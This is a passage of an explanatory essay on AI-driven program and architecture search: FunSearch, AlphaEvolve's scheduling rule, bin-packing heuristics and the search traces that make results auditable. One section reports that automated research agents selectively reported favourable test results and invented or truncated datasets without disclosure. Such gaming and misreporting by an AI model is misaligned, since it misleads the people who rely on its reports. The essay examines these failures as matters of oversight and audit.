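The agent reads the network's internal state and looks for something the network is failing to learn. On nanochat it devised its own instrument, the "phantom gradient", which measures needs that the network's current parts don't meet. The agent then writes candidate programs, ranks them by how well they meet the need, and inserts the best one into the network as a "code layer". Gradient descent keeps training the rest of the network, including how much it relies on the new layer. The agent can also change the data, the loss function and the update rule.

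One of the more unusual code layers computes gradients of the network's internal representations while the network processes an input, and uses them to correct those representations. On CLRS-Text, a set of problems about classical algorithms, an ordinary transformer handled the problem sizes in its training data but failed at sizes in between. Code layers that the agent added during training raised accuracy at those sizes from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent for its own network and raised its accuracy on two mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%.

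doubleAI also compared layers added during training with the same layers present from the start, and found that the timing mattered. The finished architecture is therefore not a complete description of the design. In the notation used earlier, training was a map from a fixed design to weights. Here the design and the weights shape each other at every stage t:

design_(t+1) = Agent(design_t, weights_t)

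weights_(t+1) = Train(design_(t+1), weights_t, data_t)

This makes it hard to test what a single code layer contributed. An engineer who deletes the layer from the finished network may overestimate its importance, because the other weights adapted to its presence. If the engineer repeats the run without allowing that layer, the agent will be working with a different network and may add different layers later. The engineer could instead replay every recorded change except that one at its original time, but the later changes would address weaknesses that the new network may not have. Varying when layers are added also greatly increases the number of possible tests. Five layers that are either present or absent give 32 combinations, but if each can enter at any of ten points in training or not at all, there are 11^5, or 161,051.

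An engineer can still answer some narrower questions. If the engineer saves the network just before the agent adds a layer, they can continue training from that point with and without the layer, using several random seeds. This shows whether the layer helped at that stage, but not whether the finished network still needs it. The agent's diagnosis may also be a better statement of purpose than most searches provide. For example, if the agent added a layer to handle problem sizes missing from the training data, anyone can test whether it helps with those sizes.

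### Letting AI run the ablations

An agent that can run 700 experiments in two days can also run the ablations. Removing each of 20 changes in turn, and training each version and the full recipe three times, takes 63 runs, or a little over five hours at five minutes each. Testing the baseline and every group of up to three changes once each would take 1,351 runs and just under five days, about twice as long as the original search. Few researchers test their own recipes so thoroughly. Agents can also remove code that is no longer needed as they go. Ferreira and colleagues instructed their code-editing agent to value a small improvement from deleting code above a large one from adding complexity.

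This reply largely succeeds for small models, but ablations become expensive as models grow. A 24-layer nanochat run takes 1.8 hours on an eight-chip machine that rents for about $24 an hour, so the 63 runs cost about $2,700 and the 1,351 runs about $58,000. At Amazon, 63 runs of 9 to 19 hours would take 24 to 50 days if the team ran them one after another. Engineers who train the largest models have to run most ablations on small ones and hope that the results carry over, although ASI-Arch's small-scale rankings mostly did not.

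Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects. An estimate for a pair of changes combines four losses, so if random seeds give each loss a standard deviation of 0.01, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.02. An estimate for three changes combines eight losses and has a standard deviation of 0.028. Halving this noise takes four times as many runs.

Someone also has to check the agents' work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) catalogs 45 ways research agents fail, from choosing an idea to reviewing the finished paper. It separately records the stage where each failure appears and its root cause, since an error that surfaces in the analysis may have begun elsewhere. An AI judge labels the failures, and the researchers compared its labels with those of human experts on 50 runs. An ablation is easier to check than a whole paper, because anyone with the code and enough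 computing power can repeat a suspicious run.

An agent doesn't learn what people want from a design by using more computing. At Amazon, the cheaper system had to produce clusters that were coherent, matched the books' genres and were large enough to browse. In more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three targets at once, and it never questioned whether they were compatible. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the conflict was built into the approach and no tuning would remove it. They solved the problem by adding a processing step after the model, in a part of the system the agent wasn't allowed to change.

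## How much it helps that discovered programs are short and readable

An engineer who suspects a fault in a discovered design can at least read it, because the search returns a program, and many of these programs are short. A person can work out by hand what a short program will do with a given input, change a line and see the effect, and sometimes prove that the output is always right. None of this is practical with a trillion weights, so a company that uses discovered code in place of a trained network may understand its own systems better.

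In Google DeepMind's announcement of FunSearch, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) wrote that the system isn't a black box because it produces programs, and that it favors very compact ones. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, said of the results, "When I study them, I learn something."

FunSearch favors short programs, but only mildly. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch groups together programs that earn identical scores on every test. When it draws a program from a group to show to the language model, the probability is proportional to e^ℓ, where ℓ runs from 0 for the longest program in the group to 1 for the shortest. The shortest program is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the longest, but length never affects a program's score. The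 team also made the programs easier to read before publication by removing unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments.

Some discovered algorithms can be proved correct. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Strassen's method of 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out its formulas and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication, and this one check covers every pair of 4×4 matrices. If a neural network did the multiplying, engineers could in practice only test it on examples.

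### A scheduling rule for Google's data centers

The best-known discovered program in industrial use assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine strands resources when it runs out of memory, say, while some of its CPUs are still free. Google's scheduler, Borg, first works out which machines have room for a job and then ranks them with a scoring function. AlphaEvolve started from the function that Google was already using and returned this one, which takes seven lines of Python:

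score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, though other objectives also affect Borg's choice. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory.

| Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
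| 4 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 | −3.25 |
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.5 |

The rule picks the machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB, and the formula shows why. The term c + m penalizes machines that the job would nearly fill. The other two terms add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of the free CPUs and memory, 2.5 when one share is twice the other, and 4.25 when it is four times the other. The rule therefore favors emptier machines and machines that the job would use evenly. Because c + m can't exceed 2, a machine with a fourfold imbalance always ranks below one with equal shares, however full the job would make either machine.

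A reader can also work out by hand how the formula behaves. When a machine has 4 free CPUs, this job's score peaks at about 19.6 GB of free memory, and more memory than that lowers the score. The formula would fail on a job that requested no CPU or no memory, because it would divide by zero. The published code calls c and m "residuals", a misleading name for the shares that the job takes. An engineer who wanted the rule to consider only balance could delete c + m, and the first and third machines in the table would then tie.

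Novikov and colleagues cite this transparency to explain why Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a network to do the ranking. They report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Borg also limits the harm the rule can do by having it rank only machines that Borg has already approved, so a bad score can waste resources but can't send a job to a machine without room for it.

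Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then deployed it across all its data centers. The rule has recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. Nobody could predict this number from the formula, or even predict that the rule would beat the old one, because the gain depends on the previous rule, the mix of jobs and the sizes of the machines. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called the result impressive but noted that Google had published too little for an in-depth evaluation.

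Even the preference for emptier machines is puzzling, because Best-Fit prefers the fullest bin. Under AlphaEvolve's rule, a machine that the job would fill exactly scores −4, the lowest possible score for a machine that the job uses evenly. Favoring emptier machines may work because jobs in a data center finish and release their resources, while items stay in their bins. Or Borg's other objectives may already encourage tight packing. The formula is compatible with both explanations.

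### Programs that taught mathematicians something

Ellenberg's remark was about FunSearch's work on cap sets, where reading the programs was useful. Take a grid of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three lie on a line. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, this produced a cap set of 512 points, a record at the time.

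Romera-Paredes and colleagues looked at the 512 points in the order the program had added them. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 points without zeros, so the program had taken half of them, but it was not obvious which half. They found a clue in the priority function, which depended heavily on whether certain pairs of coordinates matched: the second and the last, the third and the second-last, and the fourth and the third-last. The first 128 points were exactly those without zeros in which at least two of the three pairs matched.

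By further analyzing the points themselves, the team described the other groups in a similar way. They could then write down the whole cap set directly, without the priority function, and noticed that it closely resembled the Hill cap, a famous six-dimensional cap set.

The team learned even more from a program for admissible sets, related objects from which mathematicians construct large cap sets. This program looped through 12 coordinates but compared only coordinates four places apart. The coordinates therefore fell into four groups of three, and rotating the values within a group did not change the priority. The team checked the set and found the same symmetry. They then had FunSearch look only for symmetric sets, which made the search space much smaller, and it found a full-size set with 15 coordinates that it had not found before. Larger symmetric sets improved the best known lower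 bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension.

To make the 12-coordinate program easier to understand, the team had FunSearch evolve it further with a new score:

score = |A| − 10⁻⁶ · u

|A| is the number of points in the set, and u is the number of points left out despite having a higher priority than some point in the set. The team reasoned that a function with a small u would describe the set more directly and rely less on the fixed program to reject bad points. The new version was longer than the old one, but it made the groups of three easier to see. Length is thus only a rough guide to how easily people can understand a program.

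### What it means to show how a solution was reached

Fawzi and Romera Paredes wrote that FunSearch's programs "describe how those solutions were arrived at", and compared this to the way scientists show their working. For cap sets, this is true in one sense, because the program gives a procedure for building the solution, a set of 512 points.

The program doesn't show how the search found it, though. Only 4 of 140 runs produced the 512-point set, and nobody could learn this from the winning function. The function also contains no record of the candidates it replaced or of why its constants have the values they do. Scientists usually document both how to repeat a result, in a published method, and what else they tried, in a laboratory notebook.

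The claim is weaker still for bin packing and scheduling, where the program is itself the solution rather than a description of how to construct one. A reader can see what the rule does with each item or job, but has to work out separately why it works well.

### c12, a rule that people could explain by reading

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025), who have expertise in scheduling, tried to explain FunSearch's bin-packing rules. They started with c12, the easiest rule to read.

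FunSearch evolved c12 for items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and bins that hold 150. For each bin with room, the rule computes the gap that would remain after adding the item and looks up a priority for that gap. The item goes into the bin with the highest priority, or into the first such bin if several tie.

| Gap left after adding the item | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
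| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.98 |
| 19 or 20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

An empty bin is always available. Since no item is larger than 100, an empty bin always leaves a gap of at least 50 and gets a priority of 0.99. A bin that would be left with a gap of 8 to 21 is therefore never chosen. The priorities in the six rows for these gaps could be any numbers below 0.99 without changing any decisions, even though the rows look like fine adjustments. Five of the six branches could be deleted, because the last one tests whether the gap is 21 or less and would handle all of these gaps.

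Without its dead branches, c12 has two rules. It puts an item in the bin where it fits most tightly if that leaves a gap of 7 or less. Otherwise, it uses the first bin where the item would leave at least 22. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the open bins have 52 and 70 units free. Best-Fit would put it in the bin with 52, leaving a gap of 12, which is wasted because no item is smaller than 20. c12 puts it in the bin with 70, leaving 30, which a later item can use. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already given much the same explanation.

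Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simplified version of c12 that always picks the tightest fit among gaps below 7, whereas c12 treats a gap of 4 the same as a gap of 5. On 1,000 test problems with 500 items each, the two versions used the same number of bins 68.8% of the time and differed by one bin on the rest. Both used about 2.0% fewer bins than Best-Fit on average.

The explanation also suggests that c12 should fail when few items arrive, because it holds space open for later ones. Herrmann and Pallez varied the number of items and found that c12 did worse than Best-Fit on average when there were fewer than 90.

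### c14, where reading stopped working

FunSearch evolved c14 for bins that hold 100 and for sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, in which most items are of medium size and few are very small. The whole rule is three lines of arithmetic. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, where c is the capacity of an empty bin, the first line computes

f = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

The second line reverses the sign of f for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. The third line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

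The first two lines are manageable. For an item of size 20, f is 321.05 for a bin with 20 units free, 247.36 for one with 30, 89.45 for one with 60, and 26.25 for an empty bin. After the sign change, only the exact fit has a positive score, and an empty bin has the highest of the negative scores. If the code ended here, it would pack very badly, because it would use an exact fit whenever one existed and otherwise open a new bin.

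Everything useful that c14 does with partly filled bins therefore comes from the third line, and it is hard to see why that line should help. The order of the bins in the list has nothing to do with how well an item fits, yet a calculation for the same item of size 20 shows that the order can change the decision.

| Free space, in list order | Scores after two lines | Scores after the third line | Choice |
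|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, 100, 100 | −247.36, −89.45, −26.25, −26.25 | −247.36, 157.91, 63.20, 0 | The bin with 60 free |
| 60, 30, 100, 100 | −89.45, −247.36, −26.25, −26.25 | −89.45, −157.91, 221.11, 0 | A new bin |

Herrmann and Pallez then gave up on reading the formula and ran experiments. They could see from the formula that a bin scores well if it is nearly empty or if the bin before it is nearly full. This suggested comparing it with Worst-Fit, which always chooses the bin with the most free space, so they packed 50,000 items and compared the two rules' decisions one by one.

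When c14 and Worst-Fit both used a bin that already contained something, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when Worst-Fit did not, mostly when Worst-Fit's choice would have left a gap of less than about 20. Herrmann and Pallez concluded that, roughly, c14 uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise applies Worst-Fit if this leaves a gap of more than 20, and opens a new bin if it doesn't. c14's decisions still differ noticeably from this description.

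The code contains no threshold of 20 or 21. Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to find it, and they published only the ones that worked. They argue that their analysis was no different from what a complete black box would have required, which contradicts the claim that FunSearch's output is easier to interpret because it is code. Their argument seems slightly too strong, since the formula gave them the idea of comparing c14 with Worst-Fit, but the explanation came from the experiment.

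They had similar trouble with a rule that EoH, a later search system, found for the same problem. The rule combines exponentials and square roots and ignores the order of the bins. Comments in such code can also mislead. One comment describes a term as penalizing large bins, but the term rewards them by adding 0.8 to the score when a bin's free space is more than four times the item's size and only 0.3 otherwise.

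### A simpler rule with two numbers

Once Herrmann and Pallez had worked out what c12 and c14 do, they noticed that both rules follow the same principle. They turned it into a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave a gap of a or less in some bin, put it where it fits most tightly.
2. Otherwise, put it in a bin where it would leave a gap larger than b, using a standard rule such as First-Fit or Worst-Fit to choose among such bins.
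3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The new rules did slightly better than FunSearch's, even on the kinds of data for which FunSearch had evolved them.

| Item sizes | Best version | Average advantage over Best-Fit | Average advantage over FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | First-Fit with a = 5, b = 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull | Worst-Fit with a = 1, b = 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14) |

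The margins over FunSearch are small, and the comparison isn't quite even, because Herrmann and Pallez tried many pairs of numbers for each distribution, whereas FunSearch evolved c12 on just 20 problems of 120 items. The simplicity of the new rules matters more than the margins. An engineer can see what a and b are for, and if the items change, finding new values takes a few minutes on a laptop. The exact values aren't critical, since several pairs work about equally well. With a and b adjusted, the best of the new rules beat both the standard and the evolved rules on every other distribution that Herrmann and Pallez tried. Benchmarks by Sim and colleagues showed that FunSearch's own rules generalize poorly, and nobody would know which part of c14 to adjust.

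The simpler rules also made it easier to work out what could go wrong. If every item is smaller than b, a bin stops accepting items once its free space drops to around b, and the next item opens a new bin. The rule can then use up to c/(c − b) times the minimum number of bins, where c is the bin capacity. For bins that hold 100 and b = 21, this is about 27% more bins than necessary. No one has derived a comparable figure from c14's three lines.

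Herrmann and Pallez concede that they had an advantage, because FunSearch had already shown that a rule could beat Best-Fit on these problems. A researcher who doesn't know whether a better rule exists may never look for one. They also suspect that nobody had studied these distributions before, in which case the simple rule may have gone undiscovered from lack of interest rather than because it was hard to find.

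### From readable to understood

Herrmann and Pallez use a definition from earlier work on interpretability, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They conclude that someone who read c14 could not have predicted that it would beat Best-Fit.

This test is demanding, and it misses a real advantage of short code. Anyone with a calculator can predict which bin c14 will choose for the next item, as in the example above, or which machine Google's scheduling rule will rank first. Nobody can do this by hand for a large neural network. An engineer who has to explain why a job ended up on a particular machine needs only this kind of prediction. But a company that wants to use the rule with different machines and jobs needs to predict how well it will perform overall, and reading the code may not help with that at all. Similarly, anyone can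 calculate the next step of the optimizer Lion, but Google was using Lion before anyone knew what problem it solved.

Experts found c14 opaque even though they could read every line, and few people tried to explain it. By October 2025, almost two years after FunSearch was published, 744 papers had cited it, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on its bin-packing heuristics. Later researchers mostly ran their own searches for better ones.

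On the other hand, when two people seriously tried to understand c14, they succeeded. They used ordinary computers, needed no help from FunSearch's developers, and produced a better rule than the one they started with. Interpretability researchers have worked on trained networks for years without reducing any large one to three instructions and two numbers. Because c14 is short, understanding it was manageable, though it still took work.

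Even if explaining one program is manageable, explaining hundreds takes too long. Liang and colleagues interviewed eight engineers and researchers, all proficient at reading code, who spent up to an hour exploring a search with 50 candidate programs. They consistently reported that the raw code and scores didn't convey the strategy behind a program. One said there was plenty of information but none of it helped. An expert on the research team, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. The sessions were short and the problem was unfamiliar, but the same would be true of most reviews of a search's output.

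People can reduce the work by choosing simpler programs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The researchers measured each program's simplicity by counting its operations and variables, and plotted simplicity against accuracy. For their explanations, they studied the simplest programs that fit the data well rather than the most accurate ones. They treated these programs as hypotheses about how the players think. Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise published a three-line alternative to c12 that performs slightly worse but still clearly beats Best-Fit.

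### When the programs grow

Most of these examples are a few lines long, partly because early systems such as FunSearch could evolve only short functions.

The program that AlphaEvolve wrote to search for faster matrix multiplication is a larger example. It began as a standard training script. Fifteen successive edits added about 150 lines and 11 adjustable settings, including ones for several kinds of random noise, a limit that rises and falls in cycles, and penalties that push numbers toward whole or half values. Each line is easy to read, and most blocks have a comment. But the comments give only a general purpose, such as helping with exploration, and a reader can't tell which additions the program needs.

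Careful reading still turns up oddities in this program. One block is labeled in a comment as adding noise to the gradient, but it adds the noise to the solution itself, after the gradient step. The next block adds more noise to the same numbers. The only real difference is that this noise fades during the run, so a single block could do both jobs. People can trust the program's results without understanding it, because they can check each multiplication method exactly. If it were an optimizer for training language models, they would need to understand it, because no such check exists there.

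Programs also tend to grow during a search unless someone limits their length. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) reports that code became steadily more complex over searches by one family of systems, especially with the model GPT-4o. The added complexity didn't always help. Simpler programs did better on the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) found that language models tend to write overly long code during a search, which can stall progress. Controlling the length made the programs easier to interpret and the search more effective. For problems like these, people don't have to give up performance to get readable code. AlphaEvolve's users can also have a language model grade each program's simplicity and include that grade in the program's overall score.

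Newer systems edit whole codebases, which are too large for anyone to read in full before or after the search. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, a system whose agents rewrite SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be true. In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) applied the approach to ABC, a widely used program that turns logical descriptions of circuits into efficient arrangements of gates. Their version of ABC has 1.2 million lines.

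Yu and Ren's agents produced 87,749 lines of C over the whole project, and the language models cost about $2,400. A reviewer who read ten lines a minute would need 146 hours to read this code once. That would cost more than the language models did if the reviewer earned more than about $16 an hour.

Yu and Ren relied on formal checks instead. After every change, ABC's equivalence checker had to prove that each optimized test circuit computed the same function as the original. Similarly, when a SATLUTION solver reports that a formula can't be true, it must also supply a proof that another program can verify. Such checks let engineers trust an individual answer without reading the code that produced it. But they don't explain why the new version of ABC produces better circuits or guarantee that it will handle every future circuit correctly.

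At this scale, code can also look more familiar than it is. Yu and Ren found that the agents closely copied ABC's formatting, naming and comment style, so their code looks as if ABC's own developers had written it. An engineer who reads it years later may reasonably assume that someone had a reason for each threshold. But the agents were much better at adjusting existing methods than at inventing new ones, so people who know ABC will recognize most of what they find.

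The existing structure of the codebase helped too. Each of three agents worked only in its own part of ABC, so Yu and Ren could test every combination of old and new parts. They summarized the quality of the resulting circuits in one number, where 1 is the starting version and lower is better. The three new parts scored 0.962, 0.957 and 0.988 when tested separately, and 0.917 together. If the gains were independent, they would have multiplied to 0.910, so the parts interfere only a little. Engineers can trace the improvement to particular parts, though not to particular lines, because people had divided the program into parts long before the search.

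*Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* at least specified where each agent could make changes. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left this decision to the agent. Its system, EvoTrias, worked on OR-Tools, Google's optimization software, which has about 680,000 lines of code. The agent received an objective and broad permission to edit, but had to find out how the software's local search worked and which functions to change. After 50 rounds, the modified solver scored 13.2% higher than the original on 300 benchmark problems. The same agent gained only 4.6% when it refined its own work for 50 rounds without EvoTrias.

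EvoTrias returns its result as a patch, a list of the lines to add and remove. A reviewer can start with the changes and leave most of the 680,000 lines unread. But the quality of the solver depends on code spread across several functions and files, so the reviewer has to learn how these work together before the patch makes sense. The patch also shows only how the final version differs from the original. If the agent added a safeguard in round 12 to fix a problem it had caused in round 11, the reviewer won't see the problem that led to the safeguard.

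## Recovering reasons from the record of the search

A reviewer who could look up rounds 11 and 12 of the search would see why the agent added the safeguard. Software can automatically save every round, including each candidate, its score and the prompt that produced it, and can often rerun a round. Few human researchers leave such a complete record, so an automated search could be more transparent than human research.

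### What published papers leave out

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes research as a branching process that publication reduces to a single story. Over several months, people reject hypotheses, discover tricks by trial and error and weigh designs against each other. They then write a paper that omits most of the failures, and other groups repeat them. When people work through AI agents, the session logs record the failures and changes of plan as text.

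*XScientist* (2026) proposes a format for records of the search. Someone who sees only the final, successful experiment can't tell whether the result was robust, whether the metric changed partway through, or whether a failed baseline was dropped without mention.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much the logs help in detecting flaws in the work of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run experiments and write papers about them. When choosing what to report, both systems favored experiments that did well on the test data, which makes results look better than they are. Both also sometimes invented datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper. A language model asked to look for flaws of this kind was correct 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, little better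 than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

This experiment compares logs with papers, both produced by AI systems, so it doesn't show that human research is less transparent. An auditor can also question human researchers about their work. But their failed attempts are usually scattered across notebooks, deleted files and memories, and would be hard to collect.

### What a complete trace contains

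How much anyone can recover depends on what the software saved. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (May 2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues assembled EvoTrace, a dataset of search traces that stores six kinds of record.

| Record | Contents | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Task, model, starting program, budget and evaluator | The conditions of the search |
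| Candidates | Full code of every program, with its score | What each edit changed |
| Evaluations | Outputs, error messages and timings | Whether a program crashed or just did badly |
| Edges | Each program's parents and how the system combined or changed them | Which programs led to the winner |
| Contexts | The exact prompt, including any earlier programs in it | What the proposer had to work with |
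| Replay environments | Software versions, time limits and hardware | How to run a program again |

The contexts are easy to overlook. As *LabBook* (2026) explains, these systems build each prompt from a selected part of the archive, so an idea in a new program may come from an earlier program that isn't its parent. Rejected candidates matter too. GEPA, one of the search systems in EvoTrace, rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs, so a log of only the accepted programs would omit 80% of the programs it tried.

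Pelleriti and colleagues excluded any trace that they couldn't rerun with its original evaluator. Replaying a prompt exactly also requires the original language model, which its developer may withdraw. Storage is a smaller problem, since all the prompts and outputs in EvoTrace come to about 355 million tokens, or roughly 1.4 gigabytes at four characters per token.

### Which edits raise the score

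EvoTrace covers 121 runs of four search systems, with five language models as proposers. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles, and the other ten are programming problems from AtCoder, a contest site. None of the tasks involves designing an AI system, but the searches use the same kind of loop as searches that do.

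A companion tool, EvoReplay, lets researchers experiment on these traces. It can compare each program with its parent, ask a language model to classify the edit, retune the numbers in a program, or send a saved prompt to a model again to see what other responses the prompt might have produced.

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types. The most common was changing numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Edits that added or removed an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds of an improvement that other edits had. The figure was 1.61 for edits that made code more efficient and 1.55 for changes to the core algorithm. If other edits succeeded 20% of the time, for example, these three types would succeed 47%, 29% and 28% of the time.

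These labels describe what changed before the score rose, which may not be what raised it. About two thirds of the edits had more than one label. In the main example of a new library, a program started using JAX and Optax, two libraries for gradient-based optimization, and its score rose by 0.991. But the code it replaced was apparently just a placeholder comment, so almost any working program would have raised the score. When a human author independently labeled 200 edits, the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of them, and agreement was poor only for the library labels.

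Few edits leave any trace in the winning program. A typical winner was six edits from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, so an engineer can trace its ancestry by reading a handful of edits. But Smith's experiment showed that a history of successes alone makes a proposer look better than it was.

Even lines that survive into the winner may be there by accident. About 30% of the lines that the searches added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five rounds before. The share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, a program placed points in a triangle and accepted worse arrangements less and less often as it ran. One edit changed the rate of this decline, called the cooling rate, from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A later edit restored 0.99992, another removed it and yet another brought it back. The trace suggests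 that the proposer was repeatedly removing and restoring the same value, though someone who saw only the finished program might assume that the search had settled on 0.99992 for a reason.

The true share of repeated code may be lower than 30%, because the rate defined in the paper's appendix also includes lines that differ from a deleted line only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing.

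The answer format also affects what the proposer changes. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek Reasoner wrote short edits, 20% of the changed lines repeated a deleted line with new numbers, compared with 2% when it wrote whole programs. A program full of finely adjusted numbers may therefore partly reflect the format the proposer had to use.

### Replaying the breakthroughs

A search might find its best program through a lucky guess, or earlier steps might have made a good program easy to find. To investigate this, Pelleriti and colleagues selected 36 breakthroughs and sent the saved prompt for each one to a language model ten more times. The new programs usually ran and passed the evaluator's checks, but almost none was identical to the original. In the median case they reached 0.76 of the original score.

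Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that a prompt can broadly reproduce a gain, but with a different program each time. If so, many details of the winning program are arbitrary. An engineer who asks why it has a particular loop may find that another program without the loop would have done nearly as well.

However, a replay can reach 0.76 of the original score and keep none of the gain. If a parent scores 0.80 and its child scores 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 has done worse than the parent. In one of the 36 cases, the replays reached 0.96 of the original score, but Pelleriti and colleagues describe the pattern as reverting to the parent. To measure how much of a breakthrough was luck, researchers would also need to compare the replays with the parent's score, which the trace contains.

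### New structure or better numbers

A winning program often differs from its ancestors in both its structure and its numbers, and the trace alone doesn't show which difference raised the score. Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as s(θ), where s is the structure and θ is the list of adjustable numbers in it. They take a program from partway through a search, keep its structure s₀ and tune only its numbers. The tuning gap is

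Δ(s₀) = f_evo − f_BO(s₀)

where f_evo is the best score of the whole search and f_BO(s₀) is the best score that tuning can reach. A large positive gap suggests that the search went on to find a better structure. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning the earlier program would have done at least as well as the rest of the search.

For each of 36 intermediate programs, a language model chose up to eight numbers worth adjusting, and a statistical optimizer then tried 24 combinations of values. The tuning improved 22 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned program with the final winner of the search in 15 cases, and in 13 of them it matched or beat the winner. In one search, the final winner scored 0.521 and a tuned earlier program scored 0.886.

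In searches like these, later edits may have succeeded mainly by improving numerical settings. Ferreira and colleagues' results also suggest this, since tuning 14 settings in Karpathy's training script did as well as rewriting the code. A person reading the log would see new components appear and the score rise, and would probably credit the components.

The structure still matters, because the intermediate programs contained whatever improvements the search had made by then. The test also covered only mathematical tasks, where evaluation takes little compute. For an optimizer or an architecture, 24 evaluations could require training 24 models.

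### Scores on hidden tests

Some programs win because they happen to suit the evaluator's test cases. The AtCoder searches used public tests, but the contests are judged on private ones. Pelleriti and colleagues took the successive best programs from 30 runs and scored them on the private tests. Between the start and end of the search, nine runs improved on both sets, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 did not change on the private ones.

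Some of the nine losses were only a few rating points, but others were large. On one problem, a search with OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests, while a search with ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a higher public score.

Anyone with the final program and the private tests could discover such a loss. With the trace, engineers can also test each earlier winner, find the edit where the two scores began to diverge, and go back to the program before that edit.

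### Helping people read a trace

EvoReplay can process thousands of edits, but the eight people Liang and colleagues interviewed struggled with a search of 50 programs. Two found the proposer's short descriptions of its edits the most helpful part of the interface, though the descriptions were easy to miss. Others wanted to filter out weak programs or compare groups of programs.

Liang and colleagues designed EvoMaestro in response. It draws the search as a tree that spreads outward from the starting programs, with colors showing the scores. A language model summarizes the strategies tried during the search, answers questions about the code and attaches notes to individual lines. Users can also suggest an edit, merge two programs or ban a program from becoming a parent.

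The doctoral student on the research team used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days on a network routing problem. The student read in the summary that programs with time-limited searches had mostly failed, and wondered whether the best programs were using all the time available. Of the runs the student checked, the longest took 20 seconds, although the limit was 50. The student told the system to keep searching until just before the limit, and the new program raised the best score from about 44,000 to 44,500. The trace helped an expert find a specific weakness and test a remedy, but the student was a co-author with unusual knowledge and motivation.

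Twelve people then spent 25 minutes with EvoMaestro and 25 minutes with ShinkaEvolve's web interface, examining searches of about 50 programs. They rated their experience from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (higher is better) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
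| Own success at the tasks (lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The participants had to describe the strategies in each search and look for programs that exploited flaws in the evaluator, but Liang and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood the search, not how many of their answers were correct. Participants thought they had done equally well with both tools. Only EvoMaestro let them change the search, which may also have made it more pleasant to use. The study is good evidence that a better interface makes a trace less tiring to read, but weaker evidence that it helps people understand the search.

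### Trust and understanding in earlier tools

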